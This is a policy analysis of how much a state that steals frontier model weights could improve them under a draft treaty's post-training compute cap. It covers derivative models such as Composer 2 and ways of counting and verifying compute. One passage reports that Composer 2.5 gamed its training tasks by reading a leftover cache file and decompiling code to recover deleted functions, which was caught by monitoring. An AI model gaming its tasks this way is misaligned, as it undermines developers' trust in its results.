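Post-training towards a fixed score is easier than deciding what is worth trying. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, an agent that can do the engineering but reaches conclusions that experts reject would need competent people to supervise it.

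Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives a more optimistic picture. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude may also be leading the more routine projects, so its share of the progress could be smaller than its share of the work. The speed of the rise is more informative than the exact level. A model stolen in late 2026 is probably a much better research assistant than one stolen in early 2026.

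### Better methods and the same cap

If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, then in two years 10^23 FLOP will achieve what takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP today. A fixed cap would therefore loosen every year unless someone lowered it.

Published estimates of this rate differ widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the halving time for language models was 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. The last column of the table uses Ord's slope for a kind of task on which the developer had already used 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Without any progress,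 the gain would be 0.06 points.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | What 10^23 FLOP is worth after two years | Gain from using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | 2.8 × 10^23 | 0.2 points |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8× | 3.3 × 10^23 | 0.2 points |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8× | 8 × 10^23 | 0.5 points |
| Threefold a year | 3× | 9 × 10^23 | 0.6 points |
| Amodei | 4× | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.0 points |
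| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 points |

Even at the fast end of the range, two years of progress add little to the thief's gain on tasks on which the developer has already trained heavily. But if the developer had used only 10^23 FLOP on a task, threefold yearly progress would raise the thief's gain from 4.5 points to 15.

None of these estimates was made for reinforcement learning. It is a younger technique than pre-training, so it may still be improving faster, but nobody seems to have measured the rate well.

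Progress may also slow under a freeze. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that worked at small scale explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest depended on scale, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the compute used, so a laboratory limited to small runs would have missed much of this gain and might not have noticed how much better the new design was.

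Progress on this scale has also required a very large number of experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its budget for the year before. On 16 H100s at 30% of rated speed, a state could complete about 150 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each in a year. It could run many copies of the stolen model to generate ideas, but most of them would have to wait for chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which predicts very fast progress, projects that an AI company that has automated its research will use only 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

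### The runaway argument

The most worrying possibility is a feedback loop in which the stolen model finds a better training method, the state uses that method to make a better model, and the new model finds the next improvement sooner. If this continued, a fixed cap would soon stop limiting how capable the state's models could become.

Whether it continues depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose the first round of research halves the compute needed, which is one doubling of efficiency, and each later round brings r times as many doublings as the round before. If r is below 1, the total approaches a limit:

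total doublings = 1 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, the total is two doublings, which makes training four times as efficient. With r at 0.8, it is five doublings, which makes training 32 times as efficient. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Better models raise r because they are better researchers. Research gets harder once the easy improvements are gone, which lowers r, as does any shortage of chips for experiments.

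Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that these feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, which means that r in the formula is below 1. A thief under a cap should expect a lower r than a frontier company, because part of the company's loop depends on revenue. Better models earn the company more money to buy chips for the next round of experiments, while a state with a fixed number of chips cannot grow this way.

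The finding describes the models and companies of 2026, and r could rise as models take over more of the research. A loop can also be useful without running away. If r were 0.8 and the state had time for every round, its 10^23 FLOP would be equivalent to 3.2 × 10^24. By Ord's slope, that would add only about 1.8 points on a task that had already received 10^25 FLOP, but about 23 points on one that had received 10^23.

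## Open-weight derivatives that beat their base models or rivals

No state has published what it did with a stolen frontier model, but companies regularly download open weights, train them further and publish the results. They start much like a thief would, with somebody else's weights and usually without the data and tasks that produced them. Some of these derivatives are far better than the models they came from, and one comes close to the best closed models at programming. They are the best available evidence of what a thief could achieve, but training the most impressive ones took far more compute than the draft treaty would allow.

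### How far the comparison holds

Commercial derivatives are more informative than most small research experiments because some are very large models that customers use and outsiders can test. Their makers also had to improve weights that someone else had trained, as a thief would.

The comparison is weakest when the original model had little post-training. Open models have often had less than closed frontier models, which leaves more for others to add. In an extreme case, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model that had been through no reinforcement learning, and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% with roughly the compute the post-training cap allows, or less. A thief who stole a finished frontier model in late 2026 could not expect a similar improvement, because the developer would already have made those gains.

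Unlike a thief who holds the best model in the world, a company that starts from an open model can also usually find a better model to write its training examples.

Published derivatives are also mostly successes, since companies rarely announce failed training runs. On the other hand, none of these companies had to stay below 10^23 FLOP, so they had little reason to learn how much a careful team could achieve within that limit.

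### How Cursor built Composer 2

The most impressive case is Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool. Cursor released it on 19 March 2026 without saying which model it was built on. Users soon spotted references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed that this was the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, and said that Cursor had used the model through "an authorized commercial partnership".

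Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on text and images, and Moonshot published the weights of the model that resulted. If Cursor started from those weights, its position was closer to that of someone who had stolen a finished model than to DeepSeek's with R1-Zero.

Cursor compared three open models before choosing one as its base. It ignored their scores as coding agents, because reinforcement learning can change those skills drastically. Instead it tested their knowledge, among other things, with questions about programming facts that earlier Composer models had needed to look up. Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% correctly, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2 68.9%. Three closed models did better, with 92.5% for GPT-5.4, 88.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. A thief who took one of those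 would start with a base model more knowledgeable than Cursor's, and Cursor considered that knowledge important.

Cursor first continued pre-training on a mix of text that was mostly code, finishing with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. It then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real sessions in its product, with the same tools the deployed model would have. The system that ran these simulated sessions could manage hundreds of thousands of isolated virtual machines at once.

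Cursor tested whether continued pre-training helped later reinforcement learning by giving copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of the former, followed by identical amounts of the latter. The copies that had become better at predicting code also scored higher after the reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush summarises the result as better knowledge in the base "reliably translating into a better agent". A state with a small compute allowance would therefore have to divide it between the two stages.

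### What Composer 2 gained

Cursor tested the model on its own CursorBench and on two public benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual measures how well a model fixes bugs in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench measures how well it completes command-line tasks.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
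| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figures | | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

The largest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench. Its tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers, who tend to write short, vague requests. In one task, the model receives a two-sentence complaint about a false error message, along with the code and the server logs. It has to discover that another program caused the error by translating the code incorrectly. The median CursorBench solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 on the public SWE-bench tests.

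CursorBench is probably closer to real programming work than the public tests are. It is also very close to what Cursor trained the model to do, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The result is good evidence that further training can fit a model to one employer's work, but weaker evidence of how well the model programs in general.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than its base when both ran in Cursor's scaffold, but only 0.7 points higher than the 73.0 Moonshot had reported for the same base in its own tests. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from learning to use Cursor's tools. A thief could avoid the need for that training by building a scaffold that suits the stolen model. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 still scored almost 11 points above Moonshot's figure for the base, so the training did add some ability there.

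Composer 2 also overtook a stronger rival on CursorBench. Its base model scored 22 points below Claude Opus 4.6, while Composer 2 scored three points above it, though still below GPT-5.4. Composer 2 compares less well on public tests. Opus 4.6 did better on SWE-bench Multilingual, and its Terminal-Bench score of 58.0 comes from the test's official leaderboard, whereas Anthropic reported 65.4. OpenAI reported 75.1 for GPT-5.4. When Cursor tested GPT-5.4, safety filters blocked five tasks, which Cursor counted as failures.

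### Composer 2.5

Two months later Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. The first three columns of scores come from Cursor's product page, *Composer 2.5を発表*. The last column comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as reported in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. CursorBench had become harder in the meantime, so Composer 2's score on it is lower than before.

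| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench | Independent coding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 52.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 | |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8 | 80.5 | 69.4 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3 | 77.8 | 82.7 | 65 |

The independent index supports Cursor's claim to be near the frontier. Composer 2.5 came third, and it beat both rivals when they ran in Cursor's command-line tool instead of their own developers' scaffolds. It also came first on one of the index's three tests, a set of difficult software repairs. It cost an average of $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

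By this point the model solved most of Cursor's training problems and had little left to learn from them. Cursor responded with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had used for Composer 2. In one method described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent receives a working program with many tests and deletes one feature while keeping the rest running. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and the original tests check the result. A state could do the same with any well-tested software it owned, and it wouldn't need a better model than the one it was training.

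The model sometimes avoided the work. In one task it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing component. Cursor noticed these workarounds with the help of automated monitoring.

Another of Cursor's methods could be especially useful to someone without a stronger model to use as a teacher. In a session with hundreds of steps, one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final score, so ordinary reinforcement learning does little to correct it. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records the probabilities the model then gives for its next words. It then trains the model to give those probabilities without the hint, so the teacher is the same model with slightly more information. This works well for mistakes that someone can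 identify and explain, but it can't supply an insight that neither the trainer nor the model has.

Cursor also trains on its customers' reactions and releases improved checkpoints several times a day. A government that kept its derivative secret would have far fewer users to learn from.

### The compute behind Composer

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 came from the base model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor says its own additional training accounted for 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5. If the base model's training compute is known, these percentages can be used to roughly estimate Cursor's additional compute in FLOP.

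*Kimi K2.5* gives the necessary figures. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text, then continued with about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. A final stage on long documents and videos added 0.7 trillion, which makes little difference. With the standard 6N FLOP per token, the total is:

6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion = 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

If this was a quarter of Composer 2's total, Cursor contributed the other three quarters, or 1.7 × 10^25. The same calculation for Composer 2.5 gives 3.3 × 10^25.

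| Model | Base's share | Cursor's share | Cursor's training (calculated) | Multiple of the post-training cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 25% | 75% | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 170 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 330 |

These figures are calculated from rounded percentages, and Cursor's technical report gives no total in FLOP. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* supports the choice of 30 trillion tokens. It reads a chart from Cursor as assigning 7.5% of the compute each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, as expected if each took 15 trillion tokens.

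These estimates may still be too high. By the 8N formula, 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would cover about 67 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Moonshot used to train the base. A company with enough chips could do this, but it would mean an extraordinary number of attempts at coding tasks. Cursor may have been comparing chip time or cost rather than FLOP, which would inflate reinforcement learning's share because it leaves chips idle more often than pre-training does. Robinson also had a reason to emphasise Cursor's share, because users had just accused the company of hiding where its model came from.

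Even if the true figures are ten times lower than estimated, Cursor used 17 times the post-training cap for Composer 2 and 33 times for Composer 2.5. At 30% of rated speed, 16 H100s would take more than 11 years to do even that lower amount of training for Composer 2. Cursor's training would fit under the cap only if it made up less than 2% of the total FLOP, which is very hard to reconcile with a claim of 75%.

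Composer therefore shows what further training can do when hardly anything limits it. It is much less clear how much of the gain would fit under the cap, because Cursor has not published its model's scores after the first 10^23 FLOP. If CursorBench scores followed Ord's slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the first 10^23 FLOP would have added about 2 of the 25 points, or about 9 if Cursor's total compute was ten times lower than calculated. The real figure could be higher, because Ord's slope comes from mathematics and a model may learn an unfamiliar set of tools quickly.

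Compute doesn't fully explain the improvement either. By these percentages, Cursor used nearly twice as much compute to train Composer 2.5 as it did for Composer 2. Ord's slope predicts a gain of at most about 4 points from that increase, but the CursorBench score rose by 11. Either compute raises scores more on this kind of task, or the new training tasks and the hints produced much of the gain. A thief could also benefit from better training tasks, but only if it had the people and software to make them.

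Cursor has since stopped building on other companies' weights. It is training its next model from scratch with ten to twenty times the compute of its earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. One reason may be that further training of Kimi K2.5 had become less worthwhile, but any of three other reasons would be enough to explain the change. Cursor wants the new model to work beyond coding, it had drawn criticism for using a Chinese base model, and its new owner, SpaceX, has an enormous supply of chips.

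### Derivatives closer to the cap

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra is the best example of a large derivative made with roughly the permitted compute. Its reinforcement learning took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the cap. The whole project took more compute, since Nvidia also cut the original model from 405 to 253 billion weights and fine-tuned the result.

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Meta's original model scored 43.4%. Nvidia's version scored 66.4% after fine-tuning on data that included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which itself scored 71.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised the Nvidia model's score to 76.0%, above DeepSeek-R1's. Fine-tuning therefore accounted for 23 of the 33 points gained.

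That is encouraging for a thief, because it shows that a student can overtake the model it learned from. However, the 4.5-point lead over R1 was small, equal to about nine of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Nvidia also had an unusual advantage, because its student started with far more training compute than its teacher, though with hardly any training in reasoning. According to Epoch AI, Meta had trained the original Llama model with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, some 13 times the roughly 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used to pre-train R1's base.

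This is much more like stealing a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning than stealing a finished model. A state that trained such a checkpoint in the same two stages would need to choose the amount of fine-tuning carefully, because Nvidia found a trade-off between that amount and the chance that later reinforcement learning would succeed.

Longer reasoning probably explains only part of the later gain. Llama-Nemotron Ultra can also answer without reasoning at length, and reinforcement learning raised its score in that mode from 46.0% to 56.6%.

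Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* followed the same two stages with a smaller model. It has 106 billion weights, 12 billion of them active, and started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a Chinese model that its developer had not yet post-trained. Prime Intellect says it was the best model of its size in mathematics, programming, science and reasoning, and that it beat many larger ones.

A FLOP cap is much less restrictive for models with few active parameters. For a model with 12 billion active parameters, the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP allows about a trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, or 52 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each. Prime Intellect used up to 512 H200 chips, which could reach that cap in about a week at 30% of their rated speed. A longer run could still stay under the cap if the chips were often idle, as DeepSeek's seem to have been.

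### What a stronger teacher adds

DeepSeek ran the clearest comparison between learning from a teacher model and reinforcement learning. Along with R1, it released six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It had fine-tuned them on 800,000 examples connected with R1, without using reinforcement learning.

One of these started from Qwen2.5-32B and scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0%. Training on a teacher's outputs probably also took less compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and training made three passes over them, the fine-tuning took about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP. If the reinforcement learning run made as many attempts as R1-Zero, at 8,000 tokens each, it took about 10^22 FLOP.

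DeepSeek recommended distillation as an inexpensive and effective way to improve smaller models. But it expected that going beyond the existing limits of intelligence would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, which matters for a thief who has the strongest model.

The small distilled models also show that a single test can be misleading. The one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on the AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o was still the better model overall and had much broader knowledge and abilities, but it had not been trained in long mathematical reasoning.

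It is unclear whether Composer had a stronger teacher model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor has not disclosed its additional training data or which model generated the synthetic tasks. A stronger model may have supplied some of the data and some of the tasks. However, most of the training was apparently reinforcement learning on work that tests could check. A teacher matters less in that kind of training because the model learns from its own successful attempts.

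### Comparing the gains

The table arranges the main cases by compute, including s1, which researchers fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. For the three models based on Qwen2.5-32B, the starting score comes from the version Alibaba tuned as an assistant. The Composer rows use Moonshot's own figure as the starting score.

| Derivative | Score before and after | Further training (FLOP) | Stronger teacher | What improved |
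|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | AIME: 27% → 50% | 7 × 10^18 | Yes, Gemini | Mathematics and science |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | AIME: 27% → 73% | About 2 × 10^21 | Yes, R1 | Reasoning in several fields |
| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning only | AIME: 27% → 47% | Perhaps 10^22 | No | Mainly mathematics and code |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AIME: 16% → 78% | 6 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^23 | No | Mainly mathematics and code |
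| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | GPQA: 43% → 76% | 1.5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning alone | Yes, R1, in the first stage | Reasoning in several fields |
| Composer 2 | Terminal-Bench: 51% → 62% | 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 | Not disclosed | Programming |
| Composer 2.5 | Terminal-Bench: 51% → 69% | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 | Not disclosed | Programming |

Every derivative that improved greatly with less than about 10^23 FLOP started from a model with little or no training in long reasoning. Most also learned from a stronger model. The two exceptions, R1-Zero and the Qwen model trained only with reinforcement learning, did not need one because their base models could still improve easily.

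Composer is the only one of these derivatives that started from a recent, thoroughly trained model and still improved substantially. It needed at least 17 times the compute the cap allows, and its only known gains are in coding. Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialised entirely in coding and published no other results, so the model could have become worse at medicine or history without anyone outside the company noticing. The chemistry model ether0 is a better example of what a small amount of training compute can achieve, though only at a kind of work that frontier developers had neglected.

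The broadest gains came from Llama-Nemotron Ultra and INTELLECT-3, whose developers taught general reasoning to models that had not yet learned it. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can also bring general gains in a more advanced model. When Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to answer questions about images, its scores on three text-only tests rose by about two points each. These gains are useful but small, and Moonshot's graphs don't show how much compute they took.

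Treaty drafters should worry most about a derivative that starts from a heavily trained frontier model, uses no more than 10^23 FLOP, has no better teacher, and still beats the original at most kinds of work. None of these models meets all four conditions. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the companies that hold heavily trained frontier models are mostly the ones that developed them, and they constantly improve them through further training but rarely disclose how much compute an update took.

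## How treaty rules could count and check post-training

A treaty that caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP also needs to specify which computation counts and whether the count resets after each run. Otherwise, two states that accept the cap could still disagree about whether a particular run broke it. Inspectors also have to find the run, which is harder when it uses fewer chips.

### What the MIRI draft counts

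Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, and list reinforcement learning as an example. Generating rollouts is part of reinforcement learning, so it counts on the most natural reading. The definition also covers large searches for good training settings, if those searches change weights. A series of trials to tune one recipe might therefore count as a single run, although the wording is ambiguous. Operations count at their 16-bit equivalent or their actual number, whichever is higher, so switching to less precise arithmetic doesn't lower the total.

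The draft treaty's post-training cap applies to each run separately. The draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, and the compute used to train the original does not count toward later versions. It also has no article on stolen weights, so a stolen model falls under the general rule for models that existed before the agreement. The closest provision bars other parties from accessing a model without the owner's permission when the treaty's technical body tests it.

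A dispute about how to count compute could be dangerous because the draft presumes that anyone who trains above a cap without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. It allows other states to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Parties would want to agree on the counting rules before they signed.

### The same run under different rules

Suppose a state steals a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and uses another 10^23 FLOP to train it further with reinforcement learning, spending a quarter of that 10^23 on generating rollouts.

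| Counting rule | Amount counted | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run separately, with rollouts | 10^23 | 10^23 | Lawful with approval |
| Each run separately, without rollouts | 7.5 × 10^22 | 10^23 | Lawful with approval |
| All further training since the freeze | 10^23 plus any earlier runs | 10^23 | Lawful only as the first run |
| Final run plus trials | 2.4 × 10^23 or more | 10^23 | Ban |
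| Original compute inherited | 1.001 × 10^26 | 10^24 | Ban |
| Share of the original compute (EU rule) | 0.1% | 33% | No new legal duties |

The figure for trials uses the 2.4-fold ratio from *Vector Policy Optimization*, and other projects may need many more.

Leaving out rollouts makes a modest difference here but a much larger one for agents. In the agent experiments in *Divergent Paths*, generating rollouts took 89% of the compute. If it didn't count, a run of 10^23 FLOP would be recorded as 1.1 × 10^22. A cap that ignored generation would therefore be loosest for the long, practical tasks on which a derivative is most likely to improve. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act is stricter and counts compute used to produce synthetic training data.

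Inheritance is the simplest rule to apply. Any change to a model trained with more compute than the cap allows would be illegal, so inspectors would only have to check whether the weights had changed, without estimating FLOP. But a hospital that fine-tuned a large open model on a few hundred examples would break the rule just as a thief would, and so would many other ordinary users of open models.

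### Adding up a model's descendants

A cumulative cap would limit the total further training a model receives across all runs. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 15 points, as Ord's slope implies, this cap would matter mainly for tasks on which the developer had done little reinforcement learning. If the developer had already used 10^25 FLOP on a task, ten further runs at the per-run cap would add about 0.6 points in total. If it had used only 10^23 FLOP, the first run would add 4.5 points and all ten would add 15.6.

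The parties would have to decide which runs to add together. It makes more sense to count the runs in each copy's line of descent from the original model than to count every run on any copy. A worldwide total would be unworkable for open models, because about 14,000 fine-tuning runs the size of *s1* would use up the entire allowance for that model. If someone combines the weights of two derivatives, the safe choice is to add both histories.

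All this requires records, and Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives an example of a rule that would provide them. For every checkpoint, developers would send an independent body a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file but doesn't reveal the weights. An inspector who later found a model could calculate its fingerprint and look up its history. A secretly trained derivative would have no entry, which would itself be evidence of a violation.

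However, the MIRI draft requires no report for runs below 10^22 FLOP. A cumulative cap would have to extend record-keeping to these small runs or ignore those below some minimum size. Even hobbyists might need to register their models, and a stolen model's missing training records would matter only if the thief were caught with the file.

### The European one-third rule

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 330 times the MIRI draft's post-training cap of 10^23. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the threshold for the most capable class of models is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, which is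 still about 33 times the cap.

Composer 2 is one of the few known derivatives that might qualify. A third of its base model's compute is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and estimates of Cursor's further training range from 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The AI Act's rule is so much looser because its purpose is to determine who must document a model and answer for it once someone has changed it substantially. A company that crosses the Act's threshold may continue training but takes on a provider's legal duties, whereas the MIRI draft prohibits anyone from crossing its limit. A relative threshold is reasonable for dividing responsibility between two companies, but as a safety limit it would allow the most additional training on the models that are already the most capable. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover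 much of what a government might do with stolen weights.

### Checks in registered facilities

A run at the post-training cap would be hard to miss in a facility the state had declared. Inspectors would have the code and data in advance, and the draft allows only training techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for checkpoints during the run and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

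It is harder to confirm that chips declared for ordinary use aren't also training a model. Scher and colleagues point out that training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could limit those connections. Reinforcement learning makes this distinction less clear because much of it consists of running the model.

Cankaya, a MIRI researcher, expects that checking only total training FLOP would not be enough against covert development. He proposes devices that record the traffic between chips and release only fingerprints of it. Inspectors could later pick random samples and have the operator prove what the chips were doing, inside a secure room so that inspectors learn nothing else. They would need to catch only one violation to expose a cheater. The proposal is a working draft, nobody has built the devices, and Cankaya leaves open what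 scale of covert reinforcement learning would matter.

Most research on verification concerns much larger projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on pre-training and says that agreements may need to cover post-training in the future. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff, but covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 1,000 H100s running for two months at 30% of rated speed would perform about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 15 times the post-training cap.

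### Checks outside registered facilities

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping people from using monitored chips to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first to become impractical as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

They estimate that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site draws around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks much like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, the building has no distinctive outward signs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips, so a site doing a run at the post-training cap would be among the harder ones to detect.

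The estimate of 10,000 chips is weak because it comes from one open-source analysis, whose classifier missed every site under 10 megawatts in a small sample. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better than public researchers. But Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment could hide even larger sites, and that its effects need more study.

Below that size, inspectors depend on records and informants. For clusters of 16 chips, Scher and colleagues rate mandatory reporting, sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers as the most useful sources for international verification. Physical inspection helps somewhat, but satellites and electricity data do not. Under their timetable, clusters above 10,000 chips would be registered on the first day, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest over two years. A cluster of 100 H100s running at 30% of rated speed would need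 only about 39 days to perform 10^23 FLOP.

MIRI doubts that inspectors can reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s, and the commentary in the draft calls that limit "likely to be challenging". Even so, MIRI mentions that the limit might have to fall to eight H100s.

Chip registries also have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a cluster of 512 chips would be a tiny fraction of the million.

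Whistleblowers may be the best remaining source, because a secret project needs people who know what it is doing. The draft voids confidentiality agreements that would silence them and offers them and their families asylum. But Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people are involved in a project and how loyal they are, and a small training run involves few people.

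The draft also allows inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. Each inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. If one of them were the suspected thief, it could block the inspection. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services instead of the treaty's inspectors.

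### The memory limit

The draft originally based the registration requirement for clusters only on computing speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a second criterion, intended to make it harder to train a model across many small sites. A cluster must now also be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Using a simulation, MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware. The full report had not been published as of April 2026.

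The change matters most for chips with a lot of memory. Nvidia's H200 has about the same rated speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The speed criterion alone would allow 16 H200s outside registered facilities, but the memory criterion lowers the limit to nine. At 30% of rated speed, 16 H200s would take about eight months to perform 10^23 FLOP, while nine would take about 14 months.

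For very large models, the memory limit can apply before any training begins. At two bytes per weight, 640 billion weights fill the whole 1,280 gigabytes, so a state would need a registered cluster just to run a larger stolen model at that precision. Training all of a model's weights takes about eight times as much memory, which lowers the threshold to about 80 billion weights. Compressed weights and adapters need less memory, so a state could still run or fine-tune some large models without a registered cluster. The limit would also affect lawful users, who would have to use a monitored facility to run an open model with more than 640 billion weights at the same precision.

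### Lower caps

Lowering the post-training cap to 10^22 FLOP would substantially reduce a thief's gain on some tasks. By Ord's slope, the gain would fall from 4.5 points to 0.6 on a task where the developer had used 10^23 FLOP, and from 45 points to 30 where it had used only 10^20. The head of the draft's technical body could make this change immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to it.

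The burden would fall on projects such as ether0, the chemistry model, whose final training phase took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The authorities could exempt medical and other harmless work, but someone would have to judge each exemption.

A lower cap would add little in registered facilities, because inspectors can already refuse any run above 10^22 FLOP. Outside those facilities, a run that used a tenth of the compute would be even harder to find. Without better detection, a lower cap would mainly restrict people who would have reported their runs anyway.

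### Limits on research

To keep better methods from weakening the compute caps, the draft bans research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban would probably cover much of the work on reinforcement learning recipes that Khatri and colleagues published in 2025.

The case for restricting research is strongest if frontier research still depends on a small number of people. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that it involves thousands or tens of thousands. He guesses that criminal penalties and lost funding would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Inspectors could also check training code in registered facilities for unfamiliar methods, which would make secret discoveries harder to use on a large scale.

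Checks on post-training would place a heavy burden on researchers. Scher's list of 28 possible measures includes software that monitors employees' computers, resident auditors and review of papers before publication. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The draft permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, but someone would have to decide when improving a drug-discovery model counts as improving a general one.

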